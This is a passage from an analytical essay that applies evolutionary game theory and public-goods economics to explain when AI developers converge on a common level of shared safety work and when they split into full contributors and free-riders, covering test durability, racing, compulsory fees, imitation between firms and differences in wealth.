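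In simulations, Henriques and colleagues found that the way a population splits depends on the direction from which its contributions approach the branching point. Differences between individuals build up at right angles to that direction, and the population tends to split along them. If contributions to both tasks rise together, the remaining differences are between individuals that do more of one task and those that do more of the other, which favours a division of labour. If one task starts with too much work and the other with too little, contributions to the first fall as contributions to the second rise, and the population tends to split into contributors to both and free-riders on both.

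With random partners, both kinds of split give every developer an average payoff of 4.60 if both tasks have the curves of the splitting example. When developers keep the same partner, two that specialise in different tasks earn 6.00 each, while a developer that does both tasks for a free-rider earns 2.80 and the free-rider earns 9.20. Because costs decelerate, the specialists also earn more than two developers that each contribute 0.5 to both tasks, who earn 5.20 each.

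Henriques and colleagues assume that doing one of two tasks does not affect the cost of the other, which is unlikely to hold for companies. If both tasks need the same few specialists, adding a second task is expensive, so developers have more reason to specialise. If both tasks can run on the same software, a developer that has built it for one can add the other at little cost, so developers are more likely to split into those that do both tasks and those that do neither. An observer who looked at only one task could mistake a developer that specialises in the other for a free-rider.

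### Which curves fit which work

The table gives the likely shapes for five kinds of work, with the outcome the model predicts for each.

| Kind of work | Costs | Benefits | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running standard tests | A straight line after set-up | Diminish quickly | One common level if shared software keeps set-up cheap |
| Building tests and testing software | Decelerate | Others can reuse the best version | A few builders and many users |
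| Deep investigations by outsiders | Accelerate | Small up to a threshold | Similar levels, or none at all |
| Preventing accidents that would discredit the industry | Unknown | Depend largely on the weakest developer | A common level, possibly a low one |
| Research on distant risks | Unknown | The best result serves all, and the contributor keeps little | One or two contributors, or none |

The evidence is firmest for running standard tests, which has published prices and direct measurements of overlap. For building tests, decelerating costs are plausible because much of the work comes before the first run, but nobody can tell whether c2 lies below b2 without a developer's accounts. The evidence for accelerating costs in deep investigations comes from AISI's measurements and testers' reports about staff, time and access. For the last two kinds of work, the shapes come from reasoning about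 how the benefits arise, and new data could easily overturn them.

Developers could therefore converge on one kind of work while they split on another. Twelve developers might all run the same standard tests at a similar scale, using software that two of them built, so their total safety budgets would differ.

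## What happens when the payoffs do not stay fixed?

The benefit and cost curves have been fixed so far. Suppose instead that the splitting example begins with c2 = −1.0, so that later tests are only moderately cheaper than early ones. Since b2 is −1.4, below c2, all developers settle at one level, 0.33. Better testing software then gradually makes the later tests cheaper, and c2 drifts to −1.6. Contributions rise together for years, reaching 0.43 when c2 reaches −1.4. Past that point b2 is above c2, so developers that contribute slightly more or slightly less than the rest begin to gain, and contributions split.

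The split also comes late. As long as two developers respond equally fast, the gap between their contributions changes at a rate proportional to b2 − c2. If c2 falls by 0.1 a year from −1.0 to −1.6, the gap shrinks for four years and then grows. It regains its original size only after nine years, five years after a split became possible. This delay does not depend on how fast the developers respond, but new random differences between them would shorten it.

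If the curves shift too quickly for contributions to follow, only their average position matters. If c2 is at −1.0 half the time and −1.6 the other half, its average is −1.3, which is above b2, so gaps close in the long run. If it is at −1.6 three-quarters of the time and at −1.0 the rest, the average is −1.45 and gaps widen. A company that sets its safety budget once a year may never catch up with costs that change with each new model, and an industry of such companies could go years without reaching either outcome.

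### Tests that last and tests that expire

Developers' past work also changes the payoffs. In *The Durability of Public Goods*, Brown and Taddei (2007) model a public good as a stock that contributors add to and that decays by a fixed fraction in each unit of time. Payoffs depend on this stock rather than on the current number of contributors. When many developers contribute, the stock grows until free-riding has the higher payoff. Free-riders then spread, and their share keeps rising for a while past the balanced level because they still benefit from earlier work. Contributing has the higher payoff again only when the stock has run down.

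Brown and Taddei scale the payoffs of the two-choice snowdrift game so that R = 1 and P = 0. If the stock builds up and decays at the same rate u, the population approaches its usual mix in shrinking swings when

u < 4S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1).

The right-hand side is four times the speed at which the mix would return to balance if the good did not last at all. Suppose developers would need four years to close half the distance to the balanced mix if the good did not last. Swings then occur if half of a set of tests is still useful after one year.

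Such swings would usually be too faint to notice. If the tests have a half-life of two years, a full cycle takes about 36 years, and the size of the swing halves every four years. Brown and Taddei's simulations show long periods of near-universal contribution and near-universal free-riding because the good in them lasts far longer. Its half-life is 25 times as long as the mix of contributors and free-riders would take to move halfway to balance.

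Durability also affects how many developers contribute. In the splitting example, half of them contribute after a complete split. If tests lasted twice as long, that share would fall to a quarter, which would be enough to maintain the same stock. The average payoff would stay at 2.30.

Longer-lasting tests have a different effect when developers can contribute any amount. Suppose each test stays useful L times as long as in the original example. Two developers that steadily contribute x and y then have L(x + y) worth of tests in use, so b1 becomes L·b1 and b2 becomes L²·b2. The table shows where a uniform population ends up.

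| Useful life of tests (L) | Splitting example | Merging example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Nobody contributes | Splits at 0.23 |
| 0.9 | Splits at 0.45 | One level, 0.48 |
| 1 | Splits at 0.50 | One level, 0.50 |
| 1.2 | One level, 0.49 | One level, 0.49 |

When tests last longer, more old work is in use, and returns on new work diminish faster. In the splitting example, making tests last only 7 per cent longer is enough to keep developers at one level. If tests expire sooner, developers that would have stayed at one level can split, and if they expire very soon, no developer gains by doing the work.

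How long safety tests stay useful probably depends on what they consist of. A result about one model loses most of its value when the developer replaces that model. It can become outdated sooner, since AISI found that models complete longer tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget. Testing software can work for several generations of models, and a general method for finding hidden behaviour may stay useful for longer. Nobody seems to have measured how long any of these remain useful.

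When contributing is worthwhile only if others also contribute, the amount of the shared good that exists at the start can matter more than the initial number of contributors. Brown and Taddei simulated a stag hunt, a game of this kind, in which contributions normally spread if more than half of the population contributes. When the good was durable and none of it existed at the start, contributions died out even if 90 per cent of the population contributed at first. A shared incident database that starts empty could fail in the same way, and its founders could reduce that risk by loading it with records they already hold.

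### When neglect makes contributing worthwhile

Neglecting shared safety work can also make the next contribution more valuable. After a serious accident, for example, a developer may gain a great deal from testing that seemed unnecessary the year before. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models a shared environment that contributors improve and free-riders degrade. For AI developers, the environment could be how well the industry understands and controls the models it has released. In the main version of the model, contributing has the higher payoff when the environment is poor, whatever others do, and free-riding has the higher payoff when it is good.

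The population can then cycle between contributing and free-riding. When the state is poor, contributors spread and improve it, which lets free-riders spread and degrade it again. Whether the cycle lasts depends on four incentives, which the table gives for two of the examples that Weitz and colleagues simulated.

| Gain from | Swings last | Swings die out |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing in a poor state when nobody else does | 0.25 | 0.95 |
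| Contributing in a poor state when everyone else does | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Free-riding in a good state when nobody else does | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Free-riding in a good state when everyone else does | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The second and fourth rows are incentives to follow the majority, and the first and third are incentives to break with it. Swings last if the product of the incentives to follow is larger than the product of the incentives to break with the majority. In the first example, the product is 0.375 for following and 0.125 for breaking, so the swings last, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before it moves on. In the second, the products are 1.5 and 2.85, so the swings die out and the population settles at one-third contributors.

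Diminishing returns rule out lasting swings in this model. If the first set of tests is worth more than the second, a developer gains more by contributing alone than by joining others, and more by being the first to stop than by being the last. Lasting swings would require work that is worth more when others also do it, such as reporting to a shared incident database.

If developers swung this way, nearly all would contribute at some times and nearly none at others. An observer who looked at only a few years could mistake either phase for a stable common level.

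Weitz and colleagues also consider a poor state in which developers play the snowdrift game. In the earlier game with a cost of 6, the stable mix has 57 per cent contributors. If one contributor improves the state twice as fast as one free-rider degrades it, the state holds steady when one-third of developers contribute. At 57 per cent it therefore improves, free-riding becomes more attractive, and the share of contributors can fall to one-third. But if a contributor improves the state only half as fast as a free-rider degrades it, 67 per cent would have to contribute to hold it steady, so the state stays poor although most developers contribute.

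In this model, how fast the environment responds doesn't affect whether swings last. But *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) presents a more general framework, which includes environments that renew themselves or decay on their own. Lasting cycles in that framework also require the environment to change slowly relative to behaviour. The state of AI safety may change with every major release, while companies take months to hire and plan, which makes lasting cycles less likely.

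Neglect of shared safety work may not correct itself, because it could make later work more expensive, for instance if experienced testers leave the field. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models how the level of cooperation, the risk of collective failure and the cost of contributing affect one another. The model can produce stable cooperation with low risk and low costs, or universal free-riding with the highest risk and cost, depending partly on the initial share of contributors.

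### Competition over what the work produces

The basic model gives both partners the same benefit. Ito and Doebeli add a second trait, the effort that each player puts into winning a larger share of the joint reward. If a player contributes x′ and competes with effort y′, and its partner contributes x and competes with effort y, the first player earns

(x′ + x)^p · e^(εy′)/(e^(εy′) + e^(εy)) − α·x′^q − β·y′^r.

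The first term is the joint reward multiplied by the player's share, and the other two are the costs of contributing and competing. The number ε measures how strongly competitive effort affects the shares.

As long as all players are alike, each receives half, and contributions settle at the same level as they would without competition. The only difference is that competing lowers everyone's payoff.

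But competition makes a split easier. A player that contributes more helps to produce a larger reward, so it has more to gain from taking a larger share. Someone who contributes more and competes harder can therefore do better than the rest, even when either change alone would be a loss. For example, if the reward grows with the fourth root of the total contribution (p = 0.25) and the other numbers come from Ito and Doebeli's simulations, a population without competition splits only if the cost exponent q is below 0.625 (costs are linear at q = 1). Competition raises this limit to about 0.67, so costs need not decelerate as strongly for a split to occur.

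After a split, the high contributors were always the stronger competitors. The average contribution was higher than in split populations without competition, because a player that secures most of the reward gains more by adding to it. Some populations divided into three or four groups. Others repeatedly split and lost one of the groups, mostly when competitive effort had a large effect on the shares and costs were low.

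A developer that does most of the shared testing may have the most to gain from shaping standards around its own products. It would be less likely to stop contributing because it resented free-riders, since it would get more than half of the benefit. But its rivals might trust the standards less.

### When a contribution costs market position

Ito and Doebeli's players compete only for what they have jointly produced. AI developers also compete for customers, and contributing can put them at a disadvantage there, because engineers who build shared tests are not building products. Suppose a developer loses m for every unit by which its contribution exceeds its partner's, and the partner gains the same amount. With m = 0.6, the level at which contributions stop changing in the splitting example falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Because all developers contribute equally at that level, none has gained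 market position, but each earns 1.55 instead of 2.60. With m = 1.2, contributions fall to zero.

This loss is the same for each unit, so it does not affect whether developers split. Rivalry can affect this if the value of a lead changes with its size. It helps keep contributions similar when each further step ahead is worth less than the last, but makes them diverge when the market leader takes almost everything.

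Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how strongly such a contest could affect the speed of AI development. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a constant share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, spends a fixed 5 per cent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of the three would destroy the future profits of all. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

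Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before models become more dangerous. The three developers together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 per cent. A single developer in the race would require a reduction of at least 8.3 per cent. Of that figure, 0.25 percentage points cover the cost of waiting for profits, and 0.5 arise because the developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 reflect the value to the developer of better odds of winning the prize. Those odds have no value to the three together, because one of them will win at any speed.

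| | Computing for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | Differs between developers | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is assumed, and the other rows follow from the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the research share of 50 per cent and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose that share. A developer that slows down alone achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the common rule brings. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest accounts for less of the difference.

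These figures do not predict contributions to shared safety work, because the main model fixes safety effort. Gan notes that a developer free to choose would move computing from customers to safety, since serving customers earns nothing in this model. Gan also looks for outcomes in which all unrestrained developers behave alike, so the model cannot show whether they would split. The model assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date. If some of it did, each month of delay would provide less protection.

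The contest does carry over, because any safety work that slows a developer down will worsen its odds. Gan's result about how developers use safety gains also carries over. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers keep their original speed. But they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Shared safety research with the same effect would lose about a quarter of its benefit because developers would race faster. Gan applies similar reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each developer choose its own speed.

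In another model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can respond to each other by changing speed at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows as it moves further past. There are two basic types of equilibrium. In one, both firms race. In the other, called pacing, the leading firm pauses so that safety can catch up. Of these two, only racing can occur if the risk is low and only pacing if it is high, while either can occur in between.

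Shared safety work would make the threshold rise faster. Fudenberg and Koh show that this widens the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrows the range for racing, but racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. A contribution that switched the industry from racing to pacing could be worth far more than the one before it. The benefit curve would then have a jump, and tests based on small changes could miss it.

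Pacing also depends on how much rivals can see of each other's progress. When a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, the firm can build a larger lead before the other responds, so it gains more from breaking away. Shared work that reveals how capable unreleased models are would reduce that gain, but developers may want to hide this information more than any other.

### Rewards for contributors

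Developers or governments can deliberately change the payoffs, for instance with the voluntary reward fund described in *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game*. With that study's parameter values, a full contributor gains by donating to the fund only if more than one in seven of its partners is a free-rider. Such a fund can make a split between full contributors and free-riders less severe, but donations would dwindle if the split ended or if nearly everyone contributed fully.

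Customers can also provide the reward. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model users who decide whether to adopt a product on the advice of news media. The media identify a safe or unsafe developer correctly with probability q. If all users follow this advice, a safe developer wins a share q of them and an unsafe one a share 1 − q. Safety then pays if

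(2q − 1) × (value of being adopted) > extra cost of safety.

Media that are right 90 per cent of the time can support safe development when safety costs up to 80 per cent of the value of being adopted. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the limit is 20 per cent. Users must also find the information worth its price. Contributions to shared work are probably harder to reward in this way than safe products, because customers would need to know who paid for tests that every developer uses.

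### The option to stay out

A safety consortium can let developers decide whether to join. *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2015) models individuals with two traits, a contribution level and a probability of taking part. In the main simulation, groups of up to five share a pool that triples contributions, and anyone who stays out earns 1. This is the common-pool game described earlier, not a snowdrift game, so contributions would fall to zero if everyone had to take part.

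The option to leave prevents this collapse by changing the size of the groups. For each unit it contributes, a participant gets back three units divided by the number of participants, which is 1.5 in a group of two and 0.6 in a group of five. Contributing therefore brings a net gain only in small groups. When contributions are high, more individuals join, and the groups grow until contributing brings a net loss. Contributions then fall until staying out is more attractive, so the groups shrink and contributing brings a net gain again.

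In the simulations, these cycles eventually brought the population close to a contribution of 0.5 and a participation rate of 54 per cent. There, every strategy earns the same, so the population began to spread out by chance. In one run it split completely into full contributors and free-riders, and stayed split for nearly 30,000 steps. The strategies stayed varied as long as those that contributed more also took part less often. When chance broke this pattern, the population suddenly collapsed to almost a single strategy, and the process started again.

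Neither a common level nor a split was permanent, and participants gained little from the option to leave. At the balanced point everyone earns 1 on average, the same as they would earn by staying out. If everyone took part and contributed fully, they would each earn 2.

Cooperation is more likely when the same players meet repeatedly. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) reports that voluntary participation then leads to almost full cooperation, and that a small payoff for opting out is enough to produce this result. A dozen AI developers that deal with one another for years are closer to this case than to 10,000 strangers.

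Either way, a developer that stays out must go without the benefit. A consortium can limit incident reports or testing services to its members, but a developer that leaves can still use any tests the consortium publishes, and so free-rides on them.

### Compulsory fees

A compulsory fee requires developers to contribute and sets how much. Suppose every developer in the splitting example must contribute a minimum and may add more. The table shows where developers' contributions settle after a series of small changes.

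| Compulsory minimum | Contributions | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half at 1, half at 0 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 32% at 1, 68% at 0.3 | 0.52 | 2.54 |
| 0.6 | All at 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 3.24 |

A minimum contribution of 0.3 barely raises the total, because fewer developers contribute fully once the others contribute something. It still raises the average payoff by spreading the work more evenly. A minimum above about 0.54 removes the split even if developers can jump straight to full contribution, because going from the minimum to full contribution would leave them worse off. In the merging example, any minimum below 0.5 changes nothing, because developers already contribute more than that.

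Requiring developers to pay a fee can achieve more than requiring each to do a minimum amount of work, because the fees can fund a single testing body. When costs decelerate, one body can do the work at a lower total cost than several developers working separately. In the splitting example, two developers that each contribute 0.5 have a combined cost of 4.0. One body could do the same work for 3.2, and if the developers split that cost equally, each would earn 3.00 instead of 2.60.

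But money cannot replace every contribution. A testing body still needs access to unreleased models and to staff who know how a company trained them. A developer that has paid its fee may feel no further obligation to help. Someone also has to set the fee without knowing the curves, and revise it as they change.

It also matters which developers the rule covers. If all members contribute 0.9, a developer outside the rule can use their published tests without contributing and earn 4.27, while each member earns 3.24. In a race, that developer could use the difference to get ahead.

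## Do firms copy strategies as the model assumes, or choose them deliberately?

Payoffs change contributions only through how developers respond to them. Sasaki and Okada's version of the model assumes that a developer copies, almost exactly, the contribution level of one rival with a higher payoff.

Companies may not copy strategies exactly as the model assumes. A split into full contributors and free-riders becomes much harder if they combine what several rivals do, but easier if they work out what is in their own interest and all use the same shared work.

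### How practices pass between companies

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter proposed an alternative to the standard theory that firms choose whatever earns them the most. They compared a company's routines, its established ways of doing things, to genes. Routines persist from year to year, and successful ones spread.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, discuss how routines spread between companies. Employees change jobs, consultants carry methods between clients, companies imitate one another, and governments or employers' associations issue rules. Only some of these routes resemble copying from one source. A team that moves from one developer to another may bring its old testing programme almost unchanged. A new head of safety who joins an existing team is more likely to mix the habits of two companies. A consultant who has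 worked for several developers brings something from each, and a common standard gives every developer the same source.

Companies also copy each other less exactly than people do. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that people evolved their ability to imitate over millions of years, while complex organisations are recent and may be poor at recognising which parts of a practice matter. Successful transfers typically combine written instructions with personal contact and advice. If companies mix or alter what they copy too much, an evolutionary explanation no longer applies. Hodgson and Knudsen leave the question of how often this happens to empirical research.

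A developer could also copy a rival's routine without copying how much the rival contributes. Hodgson and Knudsen define routines as stored capacities, which a company keeps even when it is not using them. A developer could adopt a rival's procedure for testing models and then apply it to ten models or to one. Evidence that AI developers run the same tests would therefore not show that they copy their rivals' contribution levels, which are the trait tracked in the snowdrift model.

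In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell describe three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and powerful partners, mimetic pressure leads uncertain organisations to imitate others, and normative pressure comes from shared professional training. They describe a paradox in which people make their organisations more similar by acting rationally to change them.

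All three pressures could affect AI developers. A regulator can require every developer to run the same tests. A company that does not know how much testing is enough can look at what others do. Safety researchers who trained together and move between the same few companies are likely to agree on what counts as good practice.

### What averaging does to differences

Suppose each developer picks two others at random and adopts the midpoint of their contribution levels. If the levels have variance V, the midpoints have variance V/4 + V/4 = V/2, so each round of averaging halves the variance.

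Victorian biologists faced the same problem when they assumed that offspring were a blend of their parents. According to *Population genetics* (2024), the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory because he thought blending would soon make everyone alike and leave no variation for natural selection to act on.

In the snowdrift game, the incentive to diverge is too weak to offset this loss. In Wakano and Iwasa's equation for a large population, that incentive adds about w₂V² to the variance in each round, where V is the current variance and w₂ is 0.1 in their game. Because contributions lie between 0 and 1, V is at most 0.25, so the incentive adds at most 0.025V, while averaging removes 0.5V. Even if the developers were already as far apart as possible, the incentive would have to be at least 20 times as strong to offset the loss. Rogers (2015) likewise concludes in *Rate of Adaptive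 Evolution under Blending Inheritance* that selection has a negligible effect on variance compared with blending, unless selection is very strong.

Averaging therefore prevents a split in the splitting example, and it also removes an existing one. If half of the developers contribute 1 and half contribute 0, the typical distance from the average contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.09 after five rounds and to 0.02 after ten. Contributions converge faster when developers survey more rivals, because averaging m sources leaves 1/m of the variance.

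The common level may depend little on the benefit and cost curves. Averaging does not change the mean, so if three of 12 developers contribute fully and nine contribute nothing, they will all end up near 0.25. In both the merging and the splitting example, the incentives then favour higher contributions, but the rise will be slow because more successful levels can spread only if levels differ, and averaging removes most of the differences.

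With 12 developers and the same supply of random changes, averaging two sources leaves about 6.5 times less variance in contribution levels than copying one, so the average level changes about 6.5 times more slowly. Rogers gives a similar result for biology: a population of size N adapts 2N times more slowly when offspring blend their parents' traits than when genes pass on intact. If all AI developers contributed at the same level, that level might therefore reflect where they started rather than what benefits them most.

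Copying errors can preserve some variation. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015), which applies a model of cultural inheritance to language, notes that blending generally reduces variance, but that variance can stay stable or grow if each learner has one teacher and learns imperfectly. If each developer copies the average of two sources with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1, the standard deviation of contribution levels stays at about 0.14. The levels would still form one cluster around the middle instead of two groups.

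The size of the mistakes may also depend on how different the sources are. *Assortative pairing alone can lead to a structured biota* (2022) describes a model of cultural inheritance in which offspring vary more when their parents differ more. If the typical mistake equals half the distance between two sources, it restores exactly the variance that averaging removes. A developer that copies one of its two sources at random differs from their average by this amount. The model's forecast of a split thus depends on whether developers with two different examples choose one or compromise.

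### Copying only similar developers

Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999), in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*, showed how a population can split even when each individual has two parents. They simulated animals whose size determines what they eat, as a bird's beak size determines which seeds it can crack. Animals of similar size compete most strongly. The population first evolves towards the size with the most food, but animals of that size become so numerous that larger and smaller ones do better.

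The population split at that point when each animal had a single parent, but never when animals had two parents and mated at random, regardless of the width of the food supply or the range over which animals competed. Many genes determined size, and each offspring received a random half of each parent's genes, so large and small parents kept producing intermediate offspring. This inheritance preserves much more variation than averaging does, because the genes stay intact, but random mixing still prevented a split.

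Dieckmann and Doebeli then let a preference for similar or dissimilar mates evolve. At the crowded middle size, animals that preferred similar mates had an advantage because they produced fewer intermediate offspring. In one run, the preference was strong by generation 180, and the population had split by generation 200. The conditions for a split were only slightly stricter than when each animal had one parent. A later study, *Multimodal pattern formation in phenotype distributions of sexual populations* (2007), also says that populations in which each animal has two parents typically need some preference of this kind to divide.

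The equivalent for AI developers would be to learn only from companies that contribute about as much as they do. Developers with large safety teams might compare themselves with each other, for example, and small companies with other small companies. The separation would have to be almost complete for the split to last. If some fraction of developers in each round adopted the midpoint between a high and a low contributor, they would reduce the variance in contributions by that fraction. The incentive to diverge restores at most 2.5 per cent, so no more than about one adoption in 40 could mix the two groups.

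Animals in the simulation could also choose mates by a marker that had nothing to do with food, such as colour. The marker first had to become linked to size by chance, and the split took much longer, until about generation 1,150 in the run shown. AI developers might similarly look mainly at companies in their own country, or at companies that release their models in the same way. If one of these groups happened to contribute slightly more than another, a split could develop between them, and an observer might wrongly attribute it to national culture or release method.

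Developers have only a weak reason to become choosier about whom they copy. In the splitting example, once the population has divided, a company contributing 0.5 earns 2.25, compared with 2.30 at either end. Few managers would trace a 2 per cent difference to having copied the wrong mix of rivals.

### When developers adjust their own contributions

Under deliberate adjustment, each developer ignores how well its rivals are doing. It estimates how contributing slightly more or less would affect its own payoff, given what the others contribute, and moves in the better direction.

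If a large number of developers still meet in random pairs, the condition for a split does not change. The gap between two developers' contributions grows at a rate proportional to b2 − c2, just as it does under copying. Deliberate choice alters the forecast when all developers share one pool. If the total in the pool is S, a developer that contributes x earns B(S) − C(x), and its contribution changes at the rate

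B′(S) − C′(x).

Everyone faces the same total and therefore the same marginal benefit. When we subtract one developer's rate from another's, B′(S) cancels, and what remains is

rate of change of (x1 − x2) = −2·c2·(x1 − x2).

The gap between developers' contributions grows if each additional unit of contribution costs less than the last, and shrinks if it costs more. This holds for any number of developers and however quickly returns diminish. For other smooth cost curves, a small gap grows at the rate −C″, where C″ is the curvature of the cost curve.

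When developers are paired at random, diminishing returns help keep their contributions similar. A high contributor's projects have larger totals than a low contributor's, so its next unit of work is worth less. When all developers contribute to one pool, the next unit is worth the same to high and low contributors, and only their costs differ. With decelerating costs, the developer that already does more has a lower cost for its next unit.

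The table compares the two settings for games with diminishing returns in which a uniform group would settle at a middle level.

| Costs | Random pairs, copying | One pool, deliberate adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (c2 > 0) | One common level | One common level |
| Decelerate moderately (b2 < c2 < 0) | One common level | Split |
| Decelerate strongly (2·b2 < c2 < b2) | Split | Split |

The columns differ in how developers choose their contributions and how they share the work. Both differences matter, because copying in one pool drives all contributions towards zero. If 12 developers in random pairs adjusted deliberately, their contributions in the merging example would still converge. But a group of only two developers is a pool, because each always has the same partner.

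### Why the merging example can split

Suppose two developers in one pool have the benefit and cost curves from the merging example and start with contributions of 0.51 and 0.49. The marginal benefit is 3.60 for both. The marginal cost is 3.58 for the first and 3.62 for the second, so the first gains by contributing more and the second by contributing less. They keep moving apart until the first contributes fully and the second contributes nothing.

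Larger changes in contribution lead to the same outcome. The table shows a developer's best reply, which is the contribution that earns it the most given its partner's contribution. The top row uses a new set of curves with accelerating costs, (b1, b2, c1, c2) = (6, −1.4, 2.2, 1).

| Partner's contribution | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating costs | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
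| Merging example | 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Splitting example | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the merging example, 0.5 is the best reply to 0.5, so two developers who both contribute 0.5 have no reason to change. But if one raises its contribution to 0.6, the other's best reply is 0.26, and the first's best reply to that is full contribution. Full contribution and 0 are best replies to each other, so the split is stable.

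With accelerating costs, each developer makes up for only part of a change in its partner's contribution. Even if one starts at 1 and the other at 0, the full contributor saves more than it loses by cutting back, the free-rider gains by starting to contribute, and both end up at 0.5. The benefit curve and the cost of a full contribution, 3.2, are the same as in the splitting example, so the two games would be identical if developers could only contribute fully or not at all. The outcomes differ because a half-sized programme costs 1.35 with accelerating costs and 2.00 in the splitting example.

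A split in one pool can be more efficient than equal contributions. In the merging example, two developers who each contribute 0.5 earn 3.25 each. After the split, the contributor earns 1.7 and the free-rider 5.3, an average of 3.5, because one full programme costs less than two half-sized ones and produces the same total. In random pairs, a split lowers the average payoff because some pairs contain two contributors and others none. Sharing one pool avoids this problem, but one developer bears the entire cost.

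Each developer therefore has a reason to try to make the other one contribute. If one company dissolves its testing team early and convinces its rival that it will not hire a new one, the rival's best reply is to contribute fully. In the copying model, chance decides who free-rides, but developers that choose deliberately may compete to look unable or unwilling to help.

Larger pools may have very few contributors. If 12 developers share one pool with the curves from the merging example, the only stable outcome has one full contributor and 11 free-riders. A second full contributor would raise each developer's benefit by 1.9, or 22.8 in total. But it would bear a cost of 3.6 and receive only 1.9 itself, so no free-rider would choose to switch. With the accelerating curves, all 12 would contribute about 0.11 each.

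Pressure to resemble others can keep developers at one level even when costs decelerate. Suppose that a standard sets 0.5 as the accepted level for two developers, and that a developer loses p times the square of its distance from that level, through criticism or attention from regulators. In effect, this adds p to c2. In the merging example, c2 is −1, so any p above 1 prevents the split. At p = 1, a developer that contributed nothing or everything would lose 0.25, about 8 per cent of what it earns at the common level, so the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell describe would not have to be overwhelming to prevent a split.

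AI developers probably decide deliberately how much to contribute to shared safety work, since safety teams compete with product teams for the same computing power and staff. But to do this, they need to know roughly how much they would gain from contributing more. They can estimate the gain from a test that catches faults in their own products, but can hardly do so for research on distant risks, where they are more likely to copy their peers. Shared work with measurable returns may therefore be more likely to split developers into full contributors and free-riders than work whose value is hard to judge.

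### Identical firms with unequal strategies

Economists reached a similar conclusion without assuming an evolutionary process. Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-breaking in two-player games via strategic substitutes and diagonal nonconcavity*, identify classes of games in which two identical players never choose the same strategy in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its own choice. They apply the result to companies that invest before they compete for customers, with examples from research and development, capacity expansion, and information provision.

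This result arises when each player wants to do less as the other does more (strategic substitution), and when a player's payoff curve is not hill-shaped around the point where both do the same. Knauff (2006) explains in *Strategic complementarity and endogenous heterogeneity in oligopolistic markets* that the second property rules out any symmetric equilibrium. Each player would rather do something different from the other, even if it does not care which of them does more.

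The splitting example has both properties. When a partner contributes 0.5, a developer that matches it is at a payoff minimum and would do better at either end of the scale. The merging example has strategic substitution but no such minimum, so it keeps a symmetric equilibrium at 0.5. A search for equilibria alone would find this equal outcome and the two unequal ones. Seeing that the equal one will not last also requires knowing how developers respond to small differences.

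Amir and colleagues' result is for two players, but groups can be larger. *Uniqueness and stability in symmetric games* examines symmetric and asymmetric equilibria separately, which essentially reduces a many-player game to a two-player one. The equation for the gap in one pool allows a similar reduction, because it compares any two developers and the others' contributions cancel out.

### Developers of different sizes

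Real developers differ greatly in wealth, and these differences alone can divide them into contributors and free-riders. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard economic model of this. Each participant divides its wealth between its own use and a public good, taking the others' contributions as given. Every dollar buys the same amount of the good, so costs neither accelerate nor decelerate.

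Suppose three developers have budgets of $90 million, $60 million and $20 million. Each wants to maximise the product of the money it keeps and the total spent on shared safety work. A developer with these preferences contributes as long as the money it has left exceeds that total.

| | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Contribution | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Left for own use | 50 | 50 | 20 |

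The total is 50. The smallest developer starts with less than that, so it contributes nothing. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that this pattern is general when participants have the same preferences. Nobody below a certain threshold of wealth contributes, and those above the threshold contribute everything they have above it. All contributors therefore end up equally well off. Free-riders end up worse off than contributors because they started with less wealth, whereas in the snowdrift game a free-rider does better than a contributing partner.

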